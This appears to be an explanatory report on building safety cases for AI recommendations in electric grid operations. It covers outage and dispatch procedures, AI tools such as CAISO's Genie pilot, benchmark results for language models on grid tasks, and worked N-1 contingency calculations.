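# Safety cases for AI recommendations in electric grid operations and maintenance

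## How grid plans are made and what a safety case is

An electric transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carries power from generators to the local networks serving homes and businesses. A system operator runs the grid minute by minute, deciding, among other things, when a line may come out of service for repair and how much each power plant should produce. Some system operators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, including software that recommends decisions such as approving an outage or reducing a generator's output. A safety case for such recommendations is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that acting on them is safe enough on a given grid and for a given purpose. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the physics of the grid and on the checks that plans already go through before they are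 carried out.

### Balance, flows and limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. Batteries make this easier, but the rule still holds because a battery acts as a generator while it discharges and as demand while it charges. When demand exceeds supply, the rotating generators slow down, which lowers the frequency of the alternating current. The R Street Institute's *Physical characteristics of energy* gives the US target as near 60 hertz and lists brownouts and blackouts among the results of severe deviations.

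A contract between a power plant and a city does not affect the route the power takes. Power splits over every available path, and paths with lower impedance (the opposition a line offers to alternating current) carry more of it. The chapter *Introduction to the Energy Industry* simplifies this slightly, describing electricity as flowing over the path of least impedance rather than directly from seller to buyer. Suppose two parallel lines bring 300 megawatts (MW) into a city and one has twice the impedance of the other. The lower-impedance line then carries roughly 200 MW and the other roughly 100 MW. If operators disconnect the busier line for maintenance, all 300 MW moves to the other almost at once, whether or not that line can carry it. Engineers calculate these flows for a whole grid with a power flow, which takes generation, demand and the network's layout and gives the voltage at each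 substation and the flow on each line. The AC form solves the full equations, while the DC form is a faster linear approximation that leaves out voltage.

Flows and voltages have to stay within limits. Lines have thermal limits because current heats the metal, and an overloaded line stretches and sags towards whatever is beneath it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid. Under its control-room procedure *Mitigating SOL and IROL Exceedances* (2024), a line has a normal rating, which is the flow it can carry indefinitely, and often a higher emergency rating, which is the flow it can carry for a set time.

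Operators keep voltage within a band because low voltage stalls motors and can lead to grid collapse, while high voltage damages insulation. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work, and operators adjust it by switching capacitors in or out or by changing generator settings. By default, CAISO allows voltage to stay outside the normal band for up to 30 minutes.

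Stability limits are set so that the generators stay in step with one another and the voltage recovers after a disturbance. No meter measures this directly, so engineers simulate disturbances beforehand and use the results to set a maximum flow across a group of lines. If the flow exceeds that maximum, a contingency (the sudden loss of a piece of equipment) could make the grid unstable.

Operators treat thermal and voltage limits in the same forward-looking way. Every five minutes, CAISO's software recalculates the effect of each credible contingency. If a contingency would push a line above its highest emergency rating, that already counts as a violation. The rule that the grid must stay within its limits after losing any single credible element is called N-1. Since July 2026, under CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0310 and RC0460* (2026), operators also assess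 whether the grid is one contingency away from instability or cascading failure when several stations have severely low voltage.

### One line outage, from request to return

Suppose a company wants to replace the insulators on one of its 230-kilovolt (kV) lines in California in April. Under CAISO's *Transmission Outages* (2023), it enters the outage in CAISO's outage management system by 1 July of the year before. ISO New England's *2019 transmission-outage coordination stats and goals* (2020) gives a window of 24 months to 21 days ahead for long-term requests. April is a sensible choice. PJM's *Equipment Outages* (2020), a training course from a large system operator in the eastern United States, recommends moving outages that could harm reliability into the shoulder months, when mild weather keeps demand low.

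The company has to state the start and end times, the kind of work, how long it would need to return the line to service in an emergency, and the position of every switch and breaker involved. Other systems then reuse the switch positions. When CAISO (2014) asked its federal regulator to let it require more structured outage data, it planned to use the data in its contingency analysis, its market software and its state estimator. A state estimator calculates the most likely present state of the grid from imperfect measurements and the network model, which is the operator's digital record of what connects to what. The structured format replaced a manual process and made the modelling more accurate, but one wrong entry can now affect both the plan and the check on the plan.

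CAISO's planning engineers study the outage first, and then a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider region, studies it too. In much of the West, CAISO is also the reliability coordinator, under the name RC West, so a different desk in the same organisation does the second study. CAISO's *Outage Coordination Process* (2020) provides for rounds of study roughly 90 to 120 days, 45 to 75 days and 7 to 14 days ahead, but only the last is mandatory. The outage may not go ahead unless studies have shown acceptable performance both with the line out and after a further contingency. If the studies disagree and nobody can find a technical error, the most conservative one should prevail.

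Some outages can be approved only with extra measures, such as a limit on a nearby generator's output, and an operating plan describing those measures must accompany the outage. If the work affects a nuclear plant's requirements, the planning engineers check that the company has coordinated with the plant's operator. The engineers approve or deny the request on CAISO's behalf, but the reliability coordinator makes the final decision.

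On the day before the work, RC West runs the study again with fresher data. CAISO's *Operations Planning Analysis (Next Day)* (2023) requires outages to be submitted by 8 a.m. Software then builds 24 cases, one for each hour of the next day. For each case, it starts with the grid in its normal state, removes the equipment on outage, and adds forecast demand, exchanges with neighbouring grids and expected generation. Where forecasts are missing, RC West substitutes past values from the state estimator. Raw results are normally ready by 2 p.m. and analysed results by 4 p.m. Software does most of the case building, but an engineer validates the results and writes the final report.

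That night, the reliability coordinator's control room confirms with each transmission operator that the listed outages match the planned work. CAISO's *Outage Review and Coordination* (2024) explains that this check is needed because outages sent from another company's software sometimes fail to register. A missing outage or a changed start or end time requires a new study.

In the morning, a CAISO dispatcher reviews the day's outages and runs another power flow if necessary. The system's classification of each outage determines whether it needs final approval in real time. Approval is required for work on equipment of 500 kV and above, work on communication equipment, outages with market effects, and outages that the system has grouped with others. Unless staff have flagged them by hand, other outages can start on schedule with a notice to CAISO, and the morning review is CAISO's last check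 before the line opens. If the outage on the 230 kV line belongs to a group, the company sends an "Out OK" request, and the dispatcher either confirms it or cancels the outage and reschedules.

The owner's staff can now begin switching. They open the breakers and isolating switches at both ends of the line and earth it so that a crew can work on it. CAISO has little part in this, and its *Business Practice Manual for Outage Management* (2025) makes the facility owner alone responsible for the maintenance work and the safety of the people doing it. New England divides the job similarly. ISO New England's *Transmission Outage Scheduling* gives the system operator ultimate authority over the schedule, and a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Review of Transmission Work* requires the local control centre to confirm final approval before switching begins.

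During the work, the CAISO dispatcher keeps checking that the grid can tolerate the outage. If the times slip by more than 30 minutes or the scope of the work changes, the dispatcher reviews the outage again. When the crew has finished, the company sends an "In OK" request, and the dispatcher confirms it before the line returns to service. CAISO revises these procedures often, and its *Operating Procedures Index List* (2026) shows newer versions of several, so some deadlines may have changed.

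### Dispatch, from the day before to the next five minutes

A dispatch plan sets how much each generator, battery or flexible load should produce or use, and it is made much faster than an outage plan. Bidding opens seven days ahead and closes the day before, with results at 1 p.m., according to CAISO's *Day-ahead market*. CAISO's *Products and services* divides the calculation into a test for market power, a forward market that schedules enough generation to meet forecast demand, and a final step that commits additional plants. Committing a plant means deciding that it will run, which has to happen early because some plants take hours to start.

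The real-time market then corrects the plan with instructions every 15 and 5 minutes and, under certain grid conditions, for a single minute. Plant owners decide what to offer, the market software computes the schedule, and CAISO issues it. Nobody could work through each five-minute schedule by hand, so safety depends on the limits engineers have written into the optimisation, the contingency analysis that runs alongside it, and staff who can step in.

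### What a safety case contains

The outage procedure already resembles a safety case, because an outage stays off the schedule until studies clear it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same starting point, where a system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the usual definition, which comes from a British defence standard and ties the argument to one application in one operating environment. The paper traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and left operators to show how they met them. Safety cases are now common in nuclear power and aviation.

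A grid example fits in two lines:

> On this grid, acting on the AI's approvals of planned single-line outages is safe enough, because no approval takes effect until a separate AC power flow shows that all limits are met. This argument fails if the AI and the power flow both use a record that wrongly shows a neighbouring line in service.

The claim is that acting on the approvals is safe enough. "This grid" and "planned outages of a single line" are the context, and the case applies only within it. The argument is the part after "because". Evidence for it might include records of whether staff ever skipped the power flow calculation, and tests of how often the calculation catches an unsafe approval (a plan that the AI approves even though it would break a limit). The line beginning "Unless" is a defeater, a reason that would undermine the claim if it were true. The safety case has to cover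 the whole practice of relying on the AI, including on days when its data are bad, whereas an outage study determines only whether one plan is safe on one day.

Grid reliability rests mostly on compliance with standards rather than on safety cases. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets these standards, and CAISO's procedures cite individual requirements by number. Buhl and colleagues stress that a checklist of good practices is not a safety case, because a safety case argues for an outcome. A system operator could run every required study and still have no argument for trusting an AI's interpretation of the results.

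Safety cases can decay into paperwork, as the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed. Habli and colleagues cite that review and concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. A safety case for an AI outage planner should therefore reassure people only to the extent that its tests are sound and its authors worked to find defeaters.

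### Information, recommendations and actions

AI output in a control room can be information, such as a demand forecast or a list of the worst contingencies. It can be a recommendation, such as "approve this outage", which takes effect only if a person accepts it. It can also be an action, where the software opens a breaker or sends an instruction without anyone's approval. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as moving "from advice to action". Its measures of autonomy include who has the authority to commit to a decision and how people can override it. When the AI only makes a recommendation, a person keeps that authority, so the safety case has to cover the person's check as well as the software.

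These categories are less distinct in practice. A ranked list of contingencies is effectively a recommendation if engineers study only the top ten entries. An AI's approval of an outage at the planning stage is close to an action if the outage needs no final approval on the day.

CAISO's outage system already changes an outage to "Denied" automatically if nobody resolves a conflict in time. This seems safer than approving it by default, but a false rejection, the refusal of a plan that would have broken no limit, can leave worn equipment in service. CAISO has a rule for equipment that fails while its maintenance is on hold.

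### Two kinds of physical check

Independent physical verification can mean a physics calculation that does not rely on the AI, such as the separate power flow in the example above. It can also mean a measurement or inspection in the field, such as an instrument reading at the substation or a technician looking at a switch to see whether its blades are apart. The calculation can show that a plan would overload a line, but because it starts from the network model, it cannot show that the model has the wrong line in service. The technician can confirm the position of the switch but not tomorrow's flows.

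Neither check is independent if it relies on the same unconfirmed data as the AI. Operators already face this problem with ordinary software. When a CAISO screen shows a voltage violation, CAISO has its staff first verify that the bus (the junction in a substation where lines meet) is real and not a fictitious one in the network model, and then confirm the voltage with the transmission operator responsible for it.

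## What AI does in grid operations today

Grid operators use AI mainly to make forecasts and, more recently, to read outage requests and manuals. They have been slower to follow its recommendations on dispatch or switching. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from the international association of power engineers CIGRE, draws on a survey of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, about where they used AI or were considering it. A CIGRE working group then chose five uses that seemed mature and of wide interest: forecasting renewable generation, assessing stability, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. The survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, before most of today's language-model tools, and it mixes working systems with plans. Operators' accounts of particular tools are better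 evidence of which ones have reached control rooms.

The harm an error can do depends on what has to happen before it affects the equipment. An operator working from a wrong forecast of tomorrow's demand will see newer forecasts, and then actual demand, before the real-time market sends its last instructions. But if software recommends opening the wrong breaker and the operator opens it, power shifts to other lines almost immediately.

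### Forecasts

Most of the AI tools that energy companies have tried so far make forecasts, according to Latitude Media, a trade publication. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses two. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers who can change their consumption at short notice, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Both tools update hourly and make forecasts for two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of seven machine-learning models, and ERCOT adds a neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff read the forecasts on an internal website, so any decision based on them goes through a person.

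A bad forecast can still do damage. Suppose the battery forecast is far too high on a hot evening. Staff expect the batteries to cover the hours after sunset, so they don't start a gas plant that takes four hours to come online. By the time measurements show the batteries are running low, the plant can't start in time to help.

Forecasts have an advantage as evidence for a safety case because operators can soon check them against what happened on the grid, and can easily build up a long record of errors. That record is a guide to the future only while conditions stay similar. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that pandemic restrictions cut weekday peak demand in PJM's area by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. A drop like that is obvious. PJM staff worry more about a slow decline in a model's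 accuracy, where it is hard to decide when to retrain the model or fall back on another system.

A team of volunteers built a model to forecast PJM's net interchange, the power that PJM exchanges with its neighbours. The model did exceptionally well at some of the borders, and PJM planned to put it into production, but dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it.

### Reading outage requests: the Genie pilot

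CAISO's reliability coordination area receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing each day of outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel where Gopakumar Gopinathan spoke for CAISO. Khuhro is an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), the vendor of the software CAISO uses for this work.

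In July 2025 OATI announced that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) was piloting its AI platform, Genie. Smart Energy International (2025), in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform*, presented the pilot as a first for a US grid operator. Before the pilot, staff in the transmission, generation and reliability departments read each request, searched for similar outages and relevant procedures, entered figures into CAISO's grid software and ran calculations. Genie is meant to shorten this work. OATI had interviewed more than 200 CAISO staff over several months. It then trained Genie's models on CAISO's past outages, procedures and internal dictionary, and wrote artificial test cases for them.

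Genie consists of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Latitude Media counted four in the pilot:

- A keyword agent reads each request, including the free-text notes, and flags possible discrepancies. If the form lists one line but the note mentions work on another, a reviewer should hear about it.
- A similarity agent compares the request with past outages by equipment, location and procedure.
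- A report agent combines information from several departments into a nightly summary.
- The fourth appears to be a document finder, which picks out the few procedures, and the paragraphs in them, that matter for a given outage.

CAISO staff were testing each agent alone that July. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that he did not want to build one giant system and only then check its accuracy, because AI systems can hallucinate. The plan was to test the agents in parallel next and add them to the outage application in stages, with the pilot integrated by December 2025. Testing the agents alone makes it easier to find where an error starts, but it cannot show how one agent's error affects another's output. If the keyword agent overlooks a note about a disabled protection relay, the report agent may write a clear summary based on the wrong facts. In separate tests, the only error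 would be the keyword agent's one missed word.

CAISO planned to judge Genie first by whether it saved time. It would measure how long staff took to review one outage, scale that up to a full day, and see whether Genie reduced the total. One of its senior advisers told *MIT Technology Review*, "I don't want to overhype it".

By the 2026 panel, Genie was in production. Khuhro does not say when it went into production, so it is unclear whether OATI met the December target. The agents had also changed. One now writes the nightly report, another answers questions about procedures and past outages, citing its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises an alert as conditions change. Others combine these jobs and can start when an event triggers them. Each night the platform goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It checks the modelling and the market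 impact, compares each request with past ones and looks for keywords. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

The eight minutes are computing time. Khuhro does not report how many of the 40 staff hours remain, which is what CAISO had set out to measure, and the account gives no error rate. Asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the AI with classical methods, validating it separately for each use and each area, and keeping people in the loop. Those practices are sensible, but they do not show how often Genie overlooks something that a reviewer would have caught.

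CAISO's language is more modest than OATI's. Khuhro cites the deployment as evidence that Genie works in "a live control room". In its review of 2026, CAISO says its control-centre modernisation is an investment in "artificial intelligence readiness", cloud services, data and cybersecurity that prepares it to adopt future technology.

Genie's output can affect equipment only after an outage passes the power flow studies and approvals that CAISO already required. But if Genie leads a reviewer to accept a wrong switch position, the studies will use that position too, and the error could get through every check. This would be more likely if reviewers read only the flagged requests.

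PJM tried something similar but kept the manual process. Its staff read outage tickets to work out whether a company is about to energise new equipment, which is slow and error-prone. Few tickets involve new equipment, so a classifier could look accurate while missing most of those that do. Of the methods PJM tested, XGBoost best balanced missed tickets against false alarms. But every company wrote its tickets differently and needed its own text processing, and PJM judged the result too complex to put into production. Walter and colleagues describe identifying new equipment as a critical process that should continue to rely on human judgment.

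### Alarms and anomalies

Anomaly-detection software usually works after the event. ERCOT's market staff check real-time prices for mistakes and have found that most abnormal prices come from wrong input data in the calculation that dispatches generators. Their present method uses fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool that examines both the inputs and the prices, and early results suggest that it finds causes faster. The document that describes this tool also lists market anomaly detection among the techniques ERCOT has already deployed, so parts of the tool may be in use. If the tool misses something, ERCOT is no worse off than before, provided that staff keep the old rules running. But the tool is a weak safeguard for dispatch, because the instruction to generators has already gone out by the time an abnormal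 price appears.

Detecting an anomaly is also of little use if nobody knows what to do about it. PJM's volunteers built a tool that showed disturbances in local demand as a storm crossed the region. It was accurate enough to follow the storm, but it gave dispatchers no guidance on how to respond, and PJM discontinued it.

Alarm assistants work closer to real time. When a storm trips a line, hundreds of alarms can arrive together, many of them caused by the same fault. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, has a tool called aLLarMa that combines a graph of the data with a language model that explains the alarms (EPRI, 2026). EPRI offers aLLarMa as a public demonstration, with an early online version for a single substation, and also proposes it for training new operators. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a similar tool called SEA-IT,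 which a US national laboratory runs on its own computers with Energy Department funding.

A wrong explanation is dangerous mainly because it can delay the operator's response. If the model reports a communications fault when a transformer has tripped, an operator may wait for the signal to come back while other equipment overloads. EPRI's screen shows the explanation next to a table and a graph of the results so that operators can compare them, but they may not have time to do so during a storm.

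### Assistants for operators and engineers

Language models can also answer questions about the rules. PJM loaded its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement into Microsoft's Copilot Studio and gave a group of staff a chatbot to search them. After several months, Walter and colleagues said the chatbot was imperfect but could save a lot of time, since staff would otherwise ask an expert. Genie's question-answering agent does a similar job in production at CAISO, where Khuhro reports that procedure searches that took minutes now take seconds.

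An operator can check an answer like this by opening the cited page. This usually reveals whether the assistant misread the page, but it can easily miss an outdated page, because that page will support the wrong answer. CAISO revises its procedures often enough for this to matter.

Research groups also want assistants that run grid studies. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* describes agents that help an engineer define a study, prepare the inputs, run the simulation and check the results. Argonne National Laboratory developed a research assistant called GridMind and reports, from its own assessment, that the tool "consistently produced correct results" with several language models.

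At the panel with CAISO, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) said that language models have a good deal of general knowledge about power systems, but that they refer to types of data that do not exist in the network model and sometimes fail to follow instructions, for example by writing a query in the wrong language. PNNL therefore gives the agents well-structured data and has them call ordinary power flow software for the physics. An agent can then rerun the contingency analysis on its own recommendation. This does check the physics, but the check is not independent because the agent chooses the inputs.

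### Advice on dispatch and switching

ERCOT and PJM describe AI advice on dispatch and emergency action as possibilities or experiments. ERCOT would like AI to help with security-constrained optimal power flow, a calculation that looks for a low-cost dispatch that also survives contingencies. The calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit what it studies in real time, and machine learning might let it study more. ERCOT also imagines language models suggesting emergency measures such as load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

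ERCOT acknowledges several obstacles to using AI. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach, and few of its staff are trained to develop AI tools. Security rules for critical infrastructure restrict its use of cloud computing. ERCOT also notes that data not previously treated as sensitive may need more protection and backup once critical decisions depend on it.

During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered American Electric Power, a large utility, to shed load before any further failure, because the risk of cascading outages was too high. PJM's tools and procedures suit one contingency that overloads one piece of equipment, but that day there were 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies of concern and several limits at risk. PJM researchers later devised a method that calculates how much load to cut to relieve all the overloads together, and uses machine learning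 to propose which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed their tests, but participants in an internal discussion concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out. This seems right, since cutting too little load could let the failure spread and cutting too much would leave people without power unnecessarily.

The US government is funding research on AI for grid operations through the Genesis Mission, which joins the Department of Energy's (DOE) 17 national laboratories with universities and companies. DOE hopes to make grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. In July 2026 it chose nearly 300 first projects across all fields, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Berkeley Lab, a partner in many of them, lists two grid projects that were still waiting for final funding agreements.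 Oklahoma State University leads one on safe, physics-informed AI for grid operations, and Arizona State University leads one on resilience under uncertainty. The Arizona State team plans to develop practical tools with grid operators, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026).

PNNL leads a third project, on decisions in planning and operation. Under these first awards, teams will build research workflows that use AI and test whether these workflows speed up discovery or improve predictions (PNNL, 2026), but this work does not include deploying tools in control rooms.

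A larger award in the second phase gives Brookhaven Lab and its partners, including New York's system operator and several utilities, $14.2 million over three years for a grid foundation model, a general model that users can adapt to many tasks. Its main purpose is to simulate how new loads would affect the grid, with a target of a billion scenarios in 24 hours. At more than 11,000 scenarios a second, people could look at only a tiny sample, and software would have to check the rest.

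The same research community has released GENCO, a machine-learning model trained to imitate slower power flow calculations. Its developers tested it on a year of data from Hydro-Québec's transmission network. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* does not offer it as a replacement for real-time tools, and recommends using a conventional AC solver to recalculate any case that looks critical or suspicious.

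### How language models do on grid questions

In December 2025 EPRI published a test of language models on more than 2,100 questions about the power industry, written by 94 experts and covering 35 topics. The models included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI ran every part of the test three times on each model. The leading models answered 83% to 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and web search added 2 to 4 percentage points. When EPRI asked the same questions without the answer choices, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points. The top models scored 46% to 71% on expert-level questions.

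The lower figures are the relevant ones for a control room, because an operator who asks why a voltage is falling does not supply four possible answers. Both sets of scores are about a year old. All three models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model knows. The gap between the two formats may persist in newer models, so anyone who cites a multiple-choice score in a safety case should also report the score without answer choices.

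*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can carry out a study, whereas EPRI's test measured knowledge. It used a standard test grid with 39 substations and 46 lines and transformers that could fail. The agent had to find the most dangerous of the 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous failures. It could calculate the effects of only 80 pairs and had to submit a list of 20. Two ranking tools helped it choose which pairs to examine, and another tool let it change the dispatch to reduce overloads.

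The scoring program calculated all 1,035 pairs, kept the results hidden from the agent, and used a log of everything the agent did. The main score was the share of the 20 worst pairs that the agent had both calculated and submitted, so a correct guess without a calculation did not count. Mylonas and colleagues repeated the test at eight combinations of demand and generation, and the table gives their average scores as numbers of pairs.

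| Method | Worst 20 pairs found, calculated and submitted (average) |
|---|---|
| Calculating all 1,035 pairs | 20 |
| Simple script: try the most heavily loaded lines first | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 |
| Script combining three rankings | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 1.6 |
| Command-R | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.3 |

GPT-5.5 did much better than the other language models, but a simple script beat it. The script works because many of the worst pairs include a line that was already close to its limit. GPT-5.5's results were also erratic, with a standard deviation of about four pairs across operating conditions. This would be a problem for an operator, because average performance is a poor guide to how well the model will do on a particular study.

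The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 followed the procedure perfectly, but its scores matched those of a script that works down one of the supplied rankings from the top. Mistral-Nemo stopped early, after 28 calculations on average. Command-R found more of the dangerous pairs than its score reflects, but it submitted a list in only one of the eight runs, so control room operators would usually not have received its findings.

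None of the language models acted to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it. A script that took action lowered the average severity of the worst cases by about 8%.

These results also cover only one point in time. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models that the American Public Power Association names in EPRI's test, but stronger models have followed it, and Mylonas and colleagues do not present their pilot as a final ranking. Their test counts 52 pairs as dangerous but accepts only 20 in an answer, so even a perfect list omits 32. It also uses the DC approximation, so an agent could get full marks without considering voltage.

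## Contingency analysis and the N-1 test

System operators use contingency analysis to test whether an outage plan or a dispatch plan meets the N-1 rule. The software starts from a base case, a solved power flow for the grid as it is now or as it would be under the plan. It removes one element, solves the power flow again, and compares the new flows and voltages with the limits that apply after a failure. Then it puts the element back and repeats the test for the next one on its list. The grid passes N-1 if none of these tests finds a violation.

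In real time, the base case comes from the state estimator. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how US control rooms run the calculation. North American standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, but most operators run one every five, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to solve. In the Western Interconnection, the grid of western North America, one run can cover more than 9,000 contingencies. The software labels a contingency "harmful" if it would push equipment above its rating or a voltage outside its limits.

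Sometimes the software finds no solution for a contingency. Operators treat this as a possible voltage collapse and usually call an engineer to find out whether the model contains an error or the grid really would collapse.

### The equations

The AC power flow balances power at every bus. For bus i, the two equations are:

> Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)
>
> Qᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

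Pᵢ is the net real power supplied to the grid at bus i, so it is negative where demand exceeds generation. Qᵢ is the corresponding reactive power. V is the voltage magnitude at a bus, and θᵢⱼ is the phase angle by which the voltage at bus i leads the voltage at bus j. G and B depend on the electrical properties of the lines and on which lines are in service, so removing a line changes them and therefore the solution everywhere.

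Every bus has four quantities (P, Q, V and θ), and the engineer fixes two of them. These are P and Q at a load bus, and P and V at a generator bus, where Q is left free because the generator adjusts its reactive power to hold the voltage. One bus, the slack bus, has a fixed voltage and angle and makes up any shortfall in power from the others.

The equations can't be solved directly, so software starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. The standard method is Newton-Raphson, which *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2026) applies to contingency analysis. The software guesses the unknown voltages and angles and calculates how much the resulting powers differ from their fixed values. It then uses a straight-line approximation of the equations to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the differences are negligible. A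 contingency usually changes the grid only a little, so the base case solution is a good first guess. On a test grid with 2,869 buses, four rounds were enough for the large majority of contingencies.

The DC power flow makes three simplifications. It sets every voltage to its nominal value, ignores resistance, and assumes that the angles between neighbouring buses are small enough for the sine of an angle to equal the angle itself. The reactive power equation then drops out, and the flow on the line from i to j becomes

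> fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. Despite the name, this is still a model of an alternating-current grid. The software solves one set of linear equations and needs no guesses. If every generator and load doubles, every flow doubles too.

### A triangle that fails N-1

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 200 MW, connect buses A, B and C in a triangle. Generators at A produce 240 MW, and customers at C use all of it. Bus B has no generation or demand. The route through B has two lines, so it has twice the reactance of the direct line and carries half as much power. Line A–C carries 160 MW and the route A–B–C carries 80 MW, so no line is overloaded.

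A power transfer distribution factor is the share of a transfer between two buses that flows over a particular line. For a transfer from A to C, the factor is 2/3 for line A–C and 1/3 for each of the others. A line outage distribution factor gives the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line:

> new flow on line l = old flow on l + Lₗₖ × old flow on the lost line k

Engineers can calculate the outage factors from the transfer factors, as *Dual theory of transmission line outages* (2016) explains. If pₗₖ is the share of a transfer between the two ends of line k that flows over line l, and pₖₖ is the share that flows over k itself, then

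> Lₗₖ = pₗₖ / (1 − pₖₖ)

For the loss of A–C, the factor for A–B is (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. The new flow on A–B is 80 + 1 × 160 = 240 MW.

The denominator comes from simulating the outage without removing the line. The software adds an imaginary transfer between the ends of the line, sized so that the line carries exactly that amount. In the triangle, the transfer is 480 MW, because A–C then carries 160 + 2/3 × 480 = 480 MW. The line and the imaginary transfer cancel out, so the rest of the grid behaves as if neither existed. The other third of the transfer, 160 MW, flows through B on top of the original 80 MW.

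The lines through B would therefore carry 240 MW, above their 200 MW rating, so the grid fails N-1 even though no line is overloaded beforehand. It also fails if A–B or B–C is lost, because the direct line would then carry all 240 MW.

In larger grids the factor is often below 1, because other routes take some of the flow. Anderson and colleagues give a training example with two parallel lines, each at about 70% of its limit. An operator can estimate that losing one would put the other at 140%. The contingency analysis gives 134.8%, so the factor is about 0.93.

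Generating 40 MW at C makes the triangle pass the N-1 test. A then sends 200 MW, and the loss of any line leaves 200 MW on the remaining route, exactly at its rating. Losing the new generator also causes no overload, because the flows return to 160 and 80 MW.

Suppose a maintenance crew needs line A–B out of service. Line A–C then carries the full 200 MW, which is within its rating, and an ordinary power flow of the planned state shows no problem. But if A–C fails, C has 40 MW of generation for 240 MW of demand. Customers with at least 200 MW of demand lose power, and unless automatic equipment disconnects them almost immediately, the small generator will trip and all of C will lose power.

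The outage factor cannot detect this. With A–B out, any transfer from A to C flows entirely on line A–C, so pₖₖ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) defines the single-line factor only for "non-bridge" lines, whose loss leaves the grid in one piece. Software has to check for islands (parts of the grid that an outage cuts off) in a separate step, and some programs leave out the outages that create them. For example, *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (Artoisenet and Verstraete, 2026) removes all such outages before timing its solver, which is reasonable in a speed test. But if an AI outage planner relied on a program that left out such outages without reporting them, it would find no violations and approve the work on A–B.

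### Second failures and credible contingencies

The planned outage of A–B leaves the triangle in the same state as an unexpected failure of A–B. This is why operators also plan for N-1-1, in which one element fails, the operator adjusts the grid, and then another element fails. In its manual for transmission operations, PJM (2026) gives its staff 30 minutes after a failure to return the grid to normal ratings and protect it against the next one.

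In the triangle, preparing for the loss of A–C while A–B is out can create a new problem. C could generate all 240 MW it needs, so that nothing flows from A. But if a single generating unit supplies the 240 MW, its failure would put 240 MW on A–C and overload it. Several smaller units at C would solve the problem, as long as the loss of any one of them left no more than 200 MW to import. Anderson and colleagues describe operators testing a proposed remedy first on the present grid and then against the other contingencies. Remedies recommended by an AI tool also need to be tested against the other contingencies.

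N-2 usually means that two elements fail together, before anyone can adjust the grid, and N-k extends this to k elements. The terms are not always used strictly. *Impact of Higher-Order Structures in Power Grids' Graph* (2023), for instance, calculates N-2 as one line outage after another. If nobody changes the generation or the switching in between, the steady-state flows are the same as if both lines had failed together. In N-1-1, the operator has time to act between the two failures, so a grid can pass N-1-1 and fail N-2.

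No operator prepares for every combination of losses. The usual list in US control rooms includes single losses of equipment above 99 kV and of generators of at least 50 MW, plus pairs that one event could plausibly take out. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two lines on the same tower. PJM, however, does not normally operate for the loss of two circuits on one tower, but may when it declares "Conservative Operations", a more cautious mode. Two operators can therefore both call a plan N-1 secure after testing different lists, so a safety case should state which list was tested.

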